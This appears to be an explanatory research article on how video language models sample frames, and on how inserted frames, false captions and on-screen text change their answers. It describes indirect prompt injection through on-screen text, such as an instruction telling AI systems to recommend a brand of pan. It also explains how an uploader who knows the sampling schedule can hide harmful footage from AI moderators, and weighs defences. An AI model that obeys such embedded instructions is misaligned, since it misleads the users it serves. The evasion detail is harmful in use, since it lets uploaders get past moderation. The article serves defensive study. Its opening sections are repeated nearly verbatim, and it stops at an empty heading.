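# How inserted frames, captions and on-screen text change what AI models say about a video

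## What does a multimodal model receive when it is given a video?

A video language model is a language model that answers questions about a video. People use such models to summarise lectures and news clips, search long recordings, and check uploads for violence or other banned material. Examples include Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Software first turns the video file into a limited set of still pictures, often with sound or text, and the model cannot use anything that is left out. Someone can therefore change the answer by inserting frames, drawing text on the picture, or altering the captions or speech.

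### From file to answer

A two-minute cooking video at 30 frames per second might show the recipe along the bottom of the picture while a cook talks over it. Ordinary video software first decodes the compressed file into 3,600 still frames and a soundtrack, and it also shrinks the frames. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, compared several ways of feeding the same videos to six open-weight models and used a resolution of 448 pixels for most of their video inputs. At that size, small print that a viewer reads easily on a full-size screen may already be blurred.

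Frame sampling selects the few frames that the model receives. Uniform sampling takes a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, whatever the length of the video. Fixed-rate sampling takes frames at a constant rate, such as one per second, up to a maximum number. The stride is the time between neighbouring sampled frames. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from the cooking video give a stride of about eight seconds, and one frame per second gives a stride of one second. Some newer systems use prompt-guided sampling, which scores candidate frames for relevance to the user's question and keeps those with the highest scores.

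Each sampled frame then enters a visual encoder, a neural network trained on images. The encoder cuts the frame into small squares and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors are called visual tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the tokens for words. There are usually too many, so most systems apply token compression, which merges or drops visual tokens so that more frames fit. A small network called a projector converts the vectors to the format the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a single component that does both, merging the vectors from each two-by-two block of squares into one token and projecting the result.

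Finally, the software joins everything into one sequence. Qwen3-VL gets a text timestamp before each group of frames. *OmniCompass* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both sound and pictures, uses a typical order: a time in seconds before each frame, then the soundtrack, then the question. The language model reads this sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

The last step puts the user's question, the recipe in the picture and any transcript into the same sequence. Joining them does not mark the user's words as the instructions to follow. If the model distinguishes the user's words from the rest, it does so because of its training or labels that a developer added.

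### The token budget

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, describe the constraint behind all this thinning with a short inequality. With compression included, it reads:

N·P' + L ≤ B

Here N is the number of sampled frames, P' is the number of visual tokens per frame after compression, L is the number of text tokens, and B is the maximum number of tokens the language model accepts. Suppose the encoder produces a 14×14 grid of tokens, or 196 tokens, for each frame. Thirty-two frames then produce 32 × 196 = 6,272 visual tokens. If the system pools the grid down to 7×7, each frame has 49 tokens and the same 32 frames produce 1,568.

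Cao and colleagues use GPT-4's original limit of 8,192 tokens as their example of B. If text takes up 500 of those tokens, there is room for 39 frames at the full grid or 156 at the reduced one. The reduced grid loses detail because each frame has three quarters fewer tokens, which leaves fewer to represent a small object or a caption in a corner.

Input limits have grown a lot since then. *VideoNet* (2026), a benchmark of specialised actions, lists 1,050,000 input tokens for GPT-5.4. Long videos still require a trade-off between the number of frames and the detail in each. In Qwen3-VL, for example, each visual token covers a square of 32×32 pixels, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), so a frame of 896×896 pixels takes up 784 tokens. At that size, 2,048 frames would need about 1.6 million tokens, but the model accepts only 256K. In their own tests, Qwen3-VL's developers capped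 a video at 2,048 frames and 224K visual tokens, which leaves about 110 tokens per frame when a video reaches both caps.

### How current systems sample

As of September 2026, Google's developer documentation describes a default "static" mode that takes one frame per second and adds a timestamp every second. Developers can change the rate. Google warns that the default may miss details in rapid motion or quick scene changes.

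Resolution is a separate setting. Google's *Media resolution* page of October 2026 gives 70 tokens per video frame by default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 280 at the high setting, which it recommends for reading dense text in a video. Audio costs 25 tokens per second at every setting. The cooking video therefore costs about 11,400 tokens by default and 36,600 at high resolution, before timestamps and the question. (The September page has slightly different numbers, 66 or 258 per frame and 32 for audio. Two of these, the 258 and the 32, also appear in older documentation, so they may simply be out of date.)

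Some Gemini models now offer a second mode, in which the model itself can select which stretch of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether as frames, audio or transcript. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced this mode on 1 September. Google plans to bring it to the Gemini app and to YouTube's "Ask YouTube" feature. The mode has no fixed schedule of frames, because the selection depends on the question and on what the model has already loaded, which may well be a transcript.

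When a model takes a series of images instead of a video file, whoever calls the model decides how to sample the frames, and practice varies widely. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of very brief events, gave GPT-5.4 at most 50 frames through Amazon's interface, while *VideoNet* gave the same model up to 256. At those limits, the model receives one frame every six seconds of a five-minute video in *Moment-Video* and one about every 1.2 seconds in *VideoNet*. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, combined the frames of longer videos into two-by-two grids for GPT-5. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, sent the video file to models that accepted one and sent the others two frames per second, up to 500 frames.

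| System | Frames taken | Upper limit | Setting reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, static mode | 1 per second, adjustable | about 3 hours of video at low resolution, 1 hour at high, with a 1M-token input | Google, September 2026 |
| Gemini Flash models, agentic mode | the model chooses | depends on the question | Google, September 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 per second | 2,048 frames | *MEDit-Bench*, July 2026 |
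| GPT-5.4 | 1 per second | 50 frames | *Moment-Video*, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 per second | 256 frames | *VideoNet*, May 2026 |
| Molmo2 | 4 per second | 64 frames | *VideoNet*, May 2026 |
| InternVL3.5 | evenly spaced | 32 frames | *MEDit-Bench*, July 2026 |
| InternVL3.5 | evenly spaced | 48 frames | *VideoNet*, May 2026 |

The stated frame rate can be misleading when a video is long enough to hit the limit. Most of these systems then space the frames evenly but further apart. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a model that turns media into vectors instead of answering questions, sometimes keeps only the first frames that fit, so the model receives no images from the rest of the video.

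*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the Gemini 1.0 models, describes using 16 equally spaced frames in its benchmark tests. Cao and colleagues cite this report but incorrectly write that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later model, takes 16 uniformly spaced frames per video. They use this claim to suggest that proprietary models share the weakness they found in open ones.

The actual service appears to sample one frame per second. *ActionAtlas* (2024), another benchmark of specialised actions, found that the token count shown for a video in Google's web application was always 265 times the video's length in whole seconds. If the service took 16 frames from every video, the count would be the same for any length. The blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes an older version of Google's documentation that also gives one frame per second. Both sources describe the service in general and don't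 name 1.5 Pro, but I know of no reason why that model would differ.

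## What does a multimodal model receive when it is given a video?

A video language model is a language model that answers questions about videos. People use these models to summarise lectures and news clips, search long recordings, and check uploads for violence or other banned material. Examples include Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Software first turns the video file into a limited set of still pictures, often with sound or text, and anything left out cannot affect the answer. Someone can therefore change the answer by inserting frames, drawing text on the picture, or altering the captions or speech.

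### From file to answer

A two-minute cooking video might show the recipe along the bottom of the picture while a cook talks over it. Ordinary video software first decodes the compressed file into still frames and a soundtrack. At 30 frames per second, this video yields 3,600 frames. The software usually shrinks the frames too. *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) compared several ways of feeding the same videos to six open-weight models, and used a resolution of 448 pixels for most of its video inputs. Small print that is easily readable on a full-size screen may already be a blur at that size.

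Frame sampling means choosing the few frames to send to the model. Uniform sampling takes a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, whatever the length of the video. Fixed-rate sampling takes frames at a constant rate, such as one per second, up to a maximum number. The stride is the time between neighbouring sampled frames. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from the cooking video give a stride of about eight seconds, and one frame per second gives a stride of one second. Some newer systems use prompt-guided sampling, which scores candidate frames for relevance to the user's question and keeps those with the highest scores.

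Each sampled frame then enters a visual encoder, a neural network trained on images. The encoder divides the frame into small squares and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors are called visual tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the tokens that stand for words. There are usually too many visual tokens, so most systems merge or drop some to fit more frames, which is called token compression. A small network called a projector converts the vectors to the format that the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a single component that both merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token and projects the result.

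Finally, the software joins everything into one sequence. Qwen3-VL gets a text timestamp before each group of frames. *OmniCompass* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both sound and pictures, similarly puts a time in seconds before each frame, followed by the soundtrack and then the question. The language model reads this sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

This joining matters for injected text because the user's question, the recipe in the picture and any transcript all end up in the same sequence, and the joining itself doesn't mark the user's words as the ones to obey. If the model distinguishes the user's words from the rest, it does so because of its training or labels that a developer added.

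### The token budget

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, describe the constraint behind all this thinning with a short inequality. With compression included, it reads:

N·P' + L ≤ B

Here N is the number of sampled frames, P' is the number of visual tokens per frame after compression, L is the number of text tokens, and B is the maximum number of tokens the language model accepts. If the encoder produces a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens for each frame, 32 frames become 32 × 196 = 6,272 visual tokens. Pooling each grid down to 7×7 leaves 49 tokens per frame, or 1,568 in total.

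Cao and colleagues use a GPT-4 limit of 8,192 tokens as their example of B. If text takes up 500 of those, the rest can hold 39 frames at the full grid or 156 at the reduced one. The reduced grid loses detail because it keeps only a quarter of each frame's tokens, which leaves fewer to represent a small object or a caption in a corner.

Input limits have grown a great deal since then. *VideoNet* (2026), a benchmark of specialised actions, lists 1,050,000 input tokens for GPT-5.4. But including more frames from a long video can still mean less detail in each, as Qwen3-VL shows. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), one of its visual tokens covers 32×32 pixels, so an image of 896×896 pixels takes 784 tokens. At that rate, 2,048 separate frames would need about 1.6 million tokens, and the model's input holds 256K. In their own tests, its developers capped a video at 2,048 frames and 224K visual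 tokens, which leaves about 110 tokens per frame when a video reaches both caps.

### How current systems sample

Google's developer documentation, as of September 2026, describes a default "static" mode that takes one frame per second, processes the soundtrack as a single channel and adds a timestamp every second. Developers can change the frame rate. Google warns that the default may miss details in fast motion or quick scene changes.

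Resolution is a separate setting. Google's *Media resolution* page of October 2026 gives 70 tokens per video frame by default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, and 280 at the high setting, which Google recommends for reading dense text in a video. Audio costs 25 tokens per second at every setting. The cooking video therefore costs about 11,400 tokens by default and 36,600 at high resolution, before timestamps and the question. (The September page has slightly different numbers: 66 or 258 per frame, and 32 per second for audio.)

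In *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, Doshi and Lučić (2026) announced on 1 September another mode for some Gemini models, in which the model itself can select which part of a video to load, at what speed, and whether as frames, audio or transcript. Google plans to bring this mode to the Gemini app and to YouTube's "Ask YouTube" feature. The mode has no fixed schedule of frames, because the selection depends on the question and on what the model has already loaded, which may well be a transcript.

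When a developer passes a model a series of images instead of a video file, the developer also chooses how to sample the frames, and practice varies widely. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of very brief events, passed GPT-5.4 at most 50 frames through Amazon's interface, while *VideoNet* allowed the same model 256. At those limits, frames from a five-minute video would be six seconds apart in the first case and just over one second apart in the second. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, combined the frames of longer videos into two-by-two grids for GPT-5. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, sent the video file to models that accepted one and sent the others two frames per second, up to 500 frames. Images carry no sound, so the model receives speech only if the developer adds the audio or a transcript.

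| System | Frames taken | Upper limit | Setting reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, static mode | 1 per second, adjustable | 3 hours of video at low resolution, 1 hour at high (1M-token input) | Google, September 2026 |
| Gemini Flash models, agentic mode | the model chooses | depends on the question | Google, September 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 per second | 2,048 frames | *MEDit-Bench*, July 2026 |
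| GPT-5.4 | 1 per second | 50 frames | *Moment-Video*, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 per second | 256 frames | *VideoNet*, May 2026 |
| Molmo2 | 4 per second | 64 frames | *VideoNet*, May 2026 |
| InternVL3.5 | evenly spaced | 32 frames | *MEDit-Bench*, July 2026 |
| InternVL3.5 | evenly spaced | 48 frames | *VideoNet*, May 2026 |

The nominal sampling rate can be misleading when a video is long enough to reach the limit. Many systems then keep fewer frames, evenly spaced, which leaves longer gaps between them. Others cut off the end. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a model that turns media into vectors instead of answering questions, sometimes keeps only the first frames that fit, so it receives no images from the rest of the video.

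The omission study's claim that Gemini 1.5 Pro takes 16 uniformly spaced frames per video needs correcting. Cao and colleagues use this claim to suggest that proprietary models may share the weakness they found in open ones. But they cite *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the earlier Gemini 1.0 models, which used 16 equally spaced frames for benchmark tests.

The evidence on the service that developers used suggests that it sampled one frame per second. *ActionAtlas* (2024), another benchmark of specialised actions, found that Google's web application counted 265 tokens for each whole second of video. If the service had sampled 16 frames from every video, the count would have been the same regardless of length. The blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes an older version of Google's documentation that also gives one frame per second. Both sources describe the service in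 general and do not name 1.5 Pro, but they leave the 16-frame claim unsupported. The error does not affect the experiments of Cao and colleagues, who tested only open models, but it weakens the inference from those models to Gemini.

Benchmark settings and product defaults still differ. Google sampled video at one frame per second for most of the tests in *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, then thinned the result to at most 256 frames. A published score may therefore be based on fewer frames per second than the model would receive from a customer's upload.

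### How words reach the model

A video can deliver words to a model by five routes, and viewers do not notice them all equally.

- Pixels. Overlay text is text drawn into the frames, including burned-in captions. Viewers normally see it. The model receives it only if a sampled frame contains it, and can read it only if the letters survive resizing and compression. Some pipelines also run optical character recognition, which converts pictured text into typed text. Pipal and colleagues did this at one frame per second, so a headline could arrive as typed words even if all 16 of their sampled frames missed it.
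- Caption track. This is timed text stored beside the picture. Viewers see it only when they switch captions on, and the model receives it only if the application reads the track and passes it along.
- Transcript made by speech recognition. Viewers hear the speech but do not normally see the transcript, so they have no occasion to notice its mistakes.
- Raw audio. Viewers hear it, and a model with an audio encoder can pick words out of it directly. The six models that Pipal and colleagues tested transcribed English sitcom clips with median word error rates of 5 to 11 per cent.
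- Title and description. Viewers usually see the title, though many never open the description. For news videos, Pipal and colleagues supplied the post's caption and hashtags with every type of input.

A model does not necessarily use every channel it receives. When Pipal and colleagues removed the soundtrack from news clips, the scores of two Gemma models on seven mostly verbal categories changed by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of another model, Nemotron, fell by 0.07. Models given both extracted text and video rarely scored higher than they did with the better of the two alone; the median difference was −0.003. A model that receives both picture and transcript therefore may not check one against the other.

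### Three failures and the usual attacker

Altered videos cause three kinds of failure, and the cooking video can illustrate each.

An omission occurs when a model leaves out a scene that is plainly in the video. For example, an editor replaces four seconds of a video with footage of a robbery, and when a user asks whether the video shows a crime, the model says it does not. Researchers report the omission rate, which is the share of altered videos for which the model fails to report the inserted content.

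Here, a "false belief" is an answer that follows text contradicting the picture, and "belief" is shorthand for what the answer asserts. For example, a video shows a cook adding a spoonful from a jar clearly labelled salt, a false caption identifies it as sugar, and the model's answer is that the cook added sugar.

Obedience is when a model follows an instruction in the video as if its user had given it. For example, a video might contain on-screen text telling AI systems to recommend a brand of pan, and a model that obeys gives an advertisement to a user who asked for a summary. The technical name for placing such an instruction in material the model is asked to analyse is indirect prompt injection.

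A model may omit a scene because it received no frames from that scene, and denser sampling helps with that. But false captions and planted instructions work only if the model receives them, so denser sampling gives them more chances to affect the answer.

Most of this research assumes an attacker who can edit the video but not the model, its instructions or the user's question. Cao and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the sampling rate or compression method and cannot query the model repeatedly to refine the edit. They require the inserted material to stay visible to people, which rules out single-frame flashes. In a companion study, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an uploader trying to get harmful footage past an automated moderator without access to the moderator's weights, training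 data or prompt.

Anyone with an editing program and an account on a video platform has most of these abilities. Uploaders can usually also write the title and description and supply the caption track.

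## How does frame sampling decide whether inserted frames are seen?

Whether the sampler picks any frame of an inserted scene depends on how long the scene lasts, how far apart the sampled frames are, and whether the editor knew which frames would be sampled. Most of this can be worked out with simple arithmetic before running a model.

A model may not mention what is in a frame even if the sampler picks it. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways inserted content can get lost. The sampler may pick none of the altered frames, or it may pick some whose content then disappears during encoding and compression. The sampling schedule controls only whether altered frames are picked.

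### The exposure rule

Suppose the sampler takes one frame every s seconds, and an editor places a segment lasting t seconds at a random point in the video. The segment covers a given sampled moment if it starts no more than t seconds before it. Each sampled moment therefore has a window of t seconds in which the segment can start and still supply a frame. These windows repeat every s seconds. If t is shorter than s, they cover a fraction t/s of the possible starting points, and if t is at least s, they cover all of them. So:

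chance of at least one sampled frame = min(1, t/s)

average number of sampled frames = t/s

The number of frames sampled from a segment is always close to the average. For example, a segment lasting 2.5 strides supplies two frames half the time and three the other half.

Three cases show how much the result varies:

- Four seconds in a two-minute video, with 16 frames. Uniform samplers typically include the first and last frames, so 16 frames leave 15 gaps and the stride is 120/15 = 8 seconds. The chance of exposure is 4/8 = 0.5.
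- Three seconds in a ten-minute video, with 32 frames. The stride is 600/31, or about 19.4 seconds, and the chance is about 0.155. The sampler misses the segment roughly five times out of six.
- Three seconds at one frame per second. The segment is longer than the stride, so the sampler always catches it, with about three frames.

The rule does not account for the two ends of the video. A segment has to fit inside the video, so it almost never covers the first or last frame. Correcting for this lowers the first two figures slightly, to 0.48 and 0.151. The correction is larger for short clips with few sampled frames.

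Cao and colleagues attribute the omission of inserted scenes to frame sampling, because a 4-second clip can fit entirely between two sampled frames. A clip placed at random would do so only half the time. The omission rates they measured for clips of this length averaged above 90 per cent, so missed frames are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

They also ran a simulation, and its results agree with the rule. It inserted segments of 1 to 10 per cent of a 2,000-frame video at random positions, 10,000 times for each setting. When the sampler took 4 or 8 frames, it never took more than one from the inserted segment. With 16 frames, the same was true of segments shorter than 6 per cent of the video. This is expected, because 16 frames leave gaps of about 6.7 per cent, and a segment shorter than a gap cannot contain two samples. In a one-minute video that gap is 4 seconds, so the sampler would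 still almost always catch a 4-second clip once.

### Why longer videos are harder to cover

With a fixed number of frames, doubling the length of the video doubles the gap between sampled frames (the stride) and halves the chance of sampling a short segment. The table gives this chance for a 4-second segment at a random position. The last column assumes a sampler that takes one frame per second up to 256 frames, and spreads 256 frames evenly across longer videos.

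| Video length | 16 frames | 32 frames | 1 per second, at most 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.28 |
| 3 hours | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.09 |

The chance of missing an inserted segment entirely is 1 − t/s, where t is the segment's length and s is the gap between sampled frames. As the video gets longer, this chance rises quickly at first and then levels off as it approaches 1. For a 4-second segment and 16 frames, it is 0.5 at two minutes, 0.75 at four and 0.875 at eight. Cao and colleagues write that it grows exponentially with video length, but that does not follow from the arithmetic.

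Fixed-rate sampling avoids the problem until the video reaches the frame cap. At one frame per second with a cap of 256 frames, the stride stays at one second for videos up to about four and a quarter minutes long. For longer videos, the sampler behaves like a uniform one. If the software instead keeps only the first 256 frames, it never samples a segment near the end. Uploaders have some control over the stride because they choose the video's length.

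Rounding can also widen the gaps between sampled frames in very short clips. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) lists the frames that Qwen3-VL's software takes from five-second clips of 150 frames. At a nominal one frame per second, the software rounds the count down from five to an even number, four, and takes frames 0, 50, 99 and 149. These are about 1.7 seconds apart, so a one-second insert can fall between them. At half a frame per second, the software takes the same four frames because four is the minimum.

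No later step can make up for a frame that the sampler skipped, as Zhu and colleagues note of defences that clean up the sampled frames. They also found that sampling frames too far apart can disable VideoPure, a defence designed for video that removes tampering partly by estimating motion between neighbouring frames. When 32 frames span a whole video, neighbouring frames may be seconds apart, and the estimated motion does not match anything that happened. Across all the study's attacks, VideoPure recovered 3.4 per cent of the harmful videos that models had missed, compared with an average of 4.2 per cent for ten defences that treat each frame as a separate image.

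### When the editor knows the schedule

The exposure rule assumes the segment is placed at random. An editor who knows which moments the sampler will pick can hide a segment by fitting it between two of them. In the two-minute video, this reduces the chance of sampling the 4-second clip from 0.5 to zero. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the number of sampled frames. Under uniform sampling, an editor can use that number and the video's length to calculate the stride between sampled frames.

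An editor can use the same knowledge to do the opposite and put single frames where the sampler will pick them. At 25 frames per second, altering one frame in each second changes 4 per cent of the video. If the sampler takes one frame per second and picks the altered ones, the model receives only altered frames.

*Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) showed that inserted pictures could change the labels Google's service gave a video. The service, which was not a language model, returned labels for the objects in a video and for each shot, meaning each continuous stretch of camera footage. The researchers tested it on 24 March 2017 with three of Google's own sample videos and four pictures: a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop. The service labelled the original animal video correctly, with terms such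 as "Wildlife" and "Zoo". When they inserted the car picture once every two seconds, the top label became "Audi", with 98 per cent confidence, and every other label for the video also related to the car. The other pictures and videos gave the same kind of result. To change all the shot labels, they had to insert a picture once per second.

In a follow-up study, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) inferred that the service's labelling system processed only the first frame of each second. The service gave identical labels and confidence scores each time it processed the same file, which suggested that it sampled frames on a fixed schedule. The researchers then made a one-minute video from a single image of a building and replaced one frame in each second with an image of a car. All the labels concerned cars when the car was in the first frame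 of every second, and buildings when it was in any later frame. They found the same pattern in videos with other lengths, frame rates and compression formats.

The service reported 60 shots in every altered version, including those in which no label mentioned a car. Its shot detector had evidently picked up the changed frames, but its labelling system did not use them.

When Hosseini and colleagues inserted a picture once every two seconds, they altered half the sampled frames, and the service's labels no longer described the original content. When they inserted it less often, for some videos the service returned a mix of labels for the picture and the original content. They did not know how the service combined its frames, so the threshold of about half may be specific to it, and a language model that reads its frames in sequence could respond quite differently.

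### Choosing frames at random

Hosseini and colleagues proposed keeping the same sampling rate but picking the frames at random. Suppose an editor alters one frame in each second of a one-minute video that runs at 25 frames per second. If the sampler reads one frame per second on a fixed schedule that the editor knows, the editor can place the altered frames so that it reads all 60. If it picks a random frame from each second instead, it has a 1 in 25 chance of hitting the altered one, so over the minute it reads an average of 60/25 = 2.4 altered frames, and the rest come from the original video.

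Taking more random frames does not change this proportion. If the editor alters K of the r frames in each second and the sampler picks L of the r at random, the expected number of altered frames is KL/r per second. At two random frames per second, the sampler would pick an average of 4.8 altered frames out of 120 each minute.

The researchers could not make Google's sampler choose frames at random, so they randomised which frames they altered instead. Under a fixed sampling schedule, this produces the same mixture of altered and original frames as random sampling would if the altered frames were fixed. They replaced two randomly chosen frames in every second, or 8 per cent of the video. The service returned mostly its original labels, and none related to the inserted picture.

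Shifting the whole schedule by one random amount would be simpler but not enough, as Li and Wang (2020) explain in *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities*. The average number of altered frames is still 2.4, but the outcome is all or nothing, and an editor who can try repeatedly will eventually get the favourable shift.

| Schedule for the one-minute video | Altered frames read, on average | Typical outcome |
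|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known to the editor | 60 | all 60 every time |
| Fixed, with one random shift | 2.4 | all 60 in 1 run out of 25, otherwise none |
| A new random frame each second | 2.4 | five or fewer in 97 per cent of runs, none in 9 per cent |

Li and Wang, of Google AI and the California PATH research programme, proposed a method called jittering with reflection, which keeps the frames nearly evenly spaced. It divides the video into equal intervals and starts at a random point in the first one. For each later frame, it moves forward by the length of one interval, plus or minus a small random amount. If the new point falls outside its interval, the method reflects it back across the boundary. The method therefore takes one frame from every interval, and every moment has the same chance of being selected.

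Near-even spacing catches single segments more reliably than independent random picks from each interval. A regular schedule catches any segment that lasts at least one stride. With random picks, one can fall at the start of its interval and the next at the end of its own, leaving a gap of almost two strides, so a segment longer than one stride can be missed. If the jitter is at most a tenth of a stride, any segment longer than 1.1 strides still supplies at least one frame.

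With small jitter, however, sampling times take a while to become unpredictable. By the decay rate in Li and Wang's proof, if the jitter is at most a tenth of the interval, the starting position largely stops mattering only after about 60 samples. In a one-minute video sampled every second, the sampler would therefore tend to pick up altered frames in runs. Li and Wang's security proof shows that the chance of recurring frames escaping the sampler falls exponentially as their total duration grows, but it doesn't give this assurance for a single short insert.

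When Li and Wang tried their method on YouTube-8M, a large collection of labelled videos, accuracy on ordinary videos fell only slightly. They attribute this to the task, since identifying a video's general topic rarely depends on exactly which frames the sampler takes. Accuracy might fall more on questions about motion or the order of events.

*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes an older defence that used randomness in another way, replacing each frame with a randomly chosen nearby one, for instance within four frames either way. At 25 frames per second, this shifts frames by at most 0.16 seconds. That could disrupt an edit that depends on exact frame positions, but would hardly affect one that lasts several seconds.

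Random sampling leaves three problems largely untouched:

- Short scenes in long videos. Three seconds in a ten-minute video still has a chance of only about 0.155 with 32 frames. Randomness prevents an editor from reducing that to zero, but does not raise it. Four independent passes, each with a different random shift, would raise it to 0.49. Spending the same 128 frames on one evenly spaced pass would give 0.64.
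- Long segments. A false news clip lasting one minute supplies about a tenth of the frames from a ten-minute video under either kind of schedule.
- Text on every frame. Whichever frames the sampler picks, they all carry the text.

Random sampling can also lead a model to give different answers about the same file. This makes errors harder to reproduce, and an uploader whose video fails a check may be able to pass by submitting it again, because the sampler may select different frames.

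### Does a higher frame rate change the answers?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly vary the frame rate rather than the share of altered frames. They use videos of genuine events or generated videos, so they are indirect evidence about inserted scenes, but they show what models do with the extra frames from a higher rate.

*Moment-Video* comes closest to the case of a short insert because the answers to its questions depend on brief events. Its annotators timed 609 of these events, and 87.7 per cent lasted one second or less. A half-second event has an even chance of being sampled at one frame per second and is certain to be sampled at five. *Moment-Video* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9 to 38.3 per cent between those two rates, then slipped to 36.6 per cent at 16 frames per second. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose only from 24.1 to 25.7 per cent over the whole range, although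 its frame limit also doubled above one frame per second.

Missing frames explain only part of the errors. For 300 of the questions, reviewers checked whether the frames sampled at eight per second contained enough evidence to answer. They judged the evidence sufficient for 278 to 291 questions, depending on the model, but the open-weight models in this check answered only 21 to 32 per cent of those correctly. Removing the frames that showed the decisive events did lower accuracy, from 30.7 to 15.7 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B.

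Three other benchmarks compared two, four and eight frames per second on generated videos. *LabInstruct* (2026) uses models to grade videos of laboratory procedures, *RoboJudge* (2026) tests how well models judge videos of robots, and *WorldReasonBench* (2026) checks whether generated scenes develop plausibly.

| Benchmark and system | Measure | 2 per second | 4 per second | 8 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
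| *LabInstruct*, GPT-5.6 Sol | mean score awarded | 22.6 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| *RoboJudge*, GPT-5.5 | correlation | 0.620 | 0.618 | 0.620 |
| *RoboJudge*, Qwen3.5-9B | correlation | 0.363 | 0.401 | no further gain |
| *WorldReasonBench*, average over six closed models | accuracy, per cent | 34.9 | 37.2 | 37.6 |

The *LabInstruct* result is the most striking, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same videos more than 50% higher when it received four times as many frames. The higher scores are not necessarily more accurate. Gemini 3.7 Flash's mean score for the same videos stayed between 34.5 and 36.3 at all three frame rates. Higher frame rates also use more tokens. In *WorldReasonBench*, a five-second video took about 4,500 visual tokens at two frames per second and about 12,200 at eight.

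Sampling more frames can make answers less accurate. *LazySloth* (2026) tested clips short enough for every frame to fit into the model's input. On one set of clips, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 VL 7B fell from 47.0 per cent at one frame per second to 11.5 per cent with every frame, while that of Gemma 4 E4B stayed about the same. Raising the frame rate is therefore a risky fix unless someone has tested it on that model.

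Models can miss some content at any frame rate. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested people and models on videos whose words and shapes appear only through changes over time. People identified about 95 per cent of them at 20 or 30 frames per second, but none at one frame per second. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every rate. Newer models might do better, but the result shows that a model can receive all the frames and still leave out of its answer something that viewers see clearly.

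Denser sampling also gives little protection against an edit that covers the whole video. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* made faint changes to the pixels of 128 videos so that Qwen3-VL would describe something else, with a separate set of altered videos for each frame rate. By the paper's strictest measure, its main method succeeded on 58, 55, 63 and 61 per cent of the videos at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 frames per second. The first two settings sample the same frames, so a difference of two or three points is probably noise. The attack was no less successful with 20 sampled frames than with 4.

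## Why do models leave out inserted scenes that people see plainly?

Most of the evidence on omission comes from a study by Cao and colleagues, published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference. They took 200 ordinary videos from a public collection and added footage of violence, crime or pornography. They had ten clips per category and paired each video with one at random. They then asked each model directly whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography, whichever they had added, and counted a "no" as an omission.

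They added the clips in three ways:

- Replacement. The clip fills the whole frame for four seconds, starting at a random point.
- Corner picture. The clip plays in the bottom right corner for the whole video, at 0.2 of the frame's height and width.
- Overlay. The clip covers the whole frame for the whole video at 50 per cent opacity, so viewers see both pictures at once.

The table gives the omission rate for each of the five open models, averaged over the three categories.

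| Model | Replacement | Corner picture | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The averages hide large differences between categories. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B missed 41 per cent of the pornographic clips placed in the corner, the lowest miss rate in the study, but 97 per cent of the violent ones. With only ten clips per category, a few unusual clips could shift these rates.

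An omission rate alone doesn't show whether a model can recognise the clips, because a model that answers "no" to everything would have a rate of 100 per cent. Cao and colleagues partly answered this question for LLaVA-Video-7B by enlarging the corner picture in steps until it filled the frame, using 50 of the videos. Once the picture reached half the frame's height and width, the model missed fewer than 20 per cent of the clips in every category. Omission of crime clips fluctuated at larger sizes, but the model could recognise most of the footage when it was large and always on screen. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video hardly improved as the picture grew to 0.3 of the frame's height and width. They may have failed to recognise the clips, or they may just rarely answer "yes".

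### How much of this is due to skipped frames?

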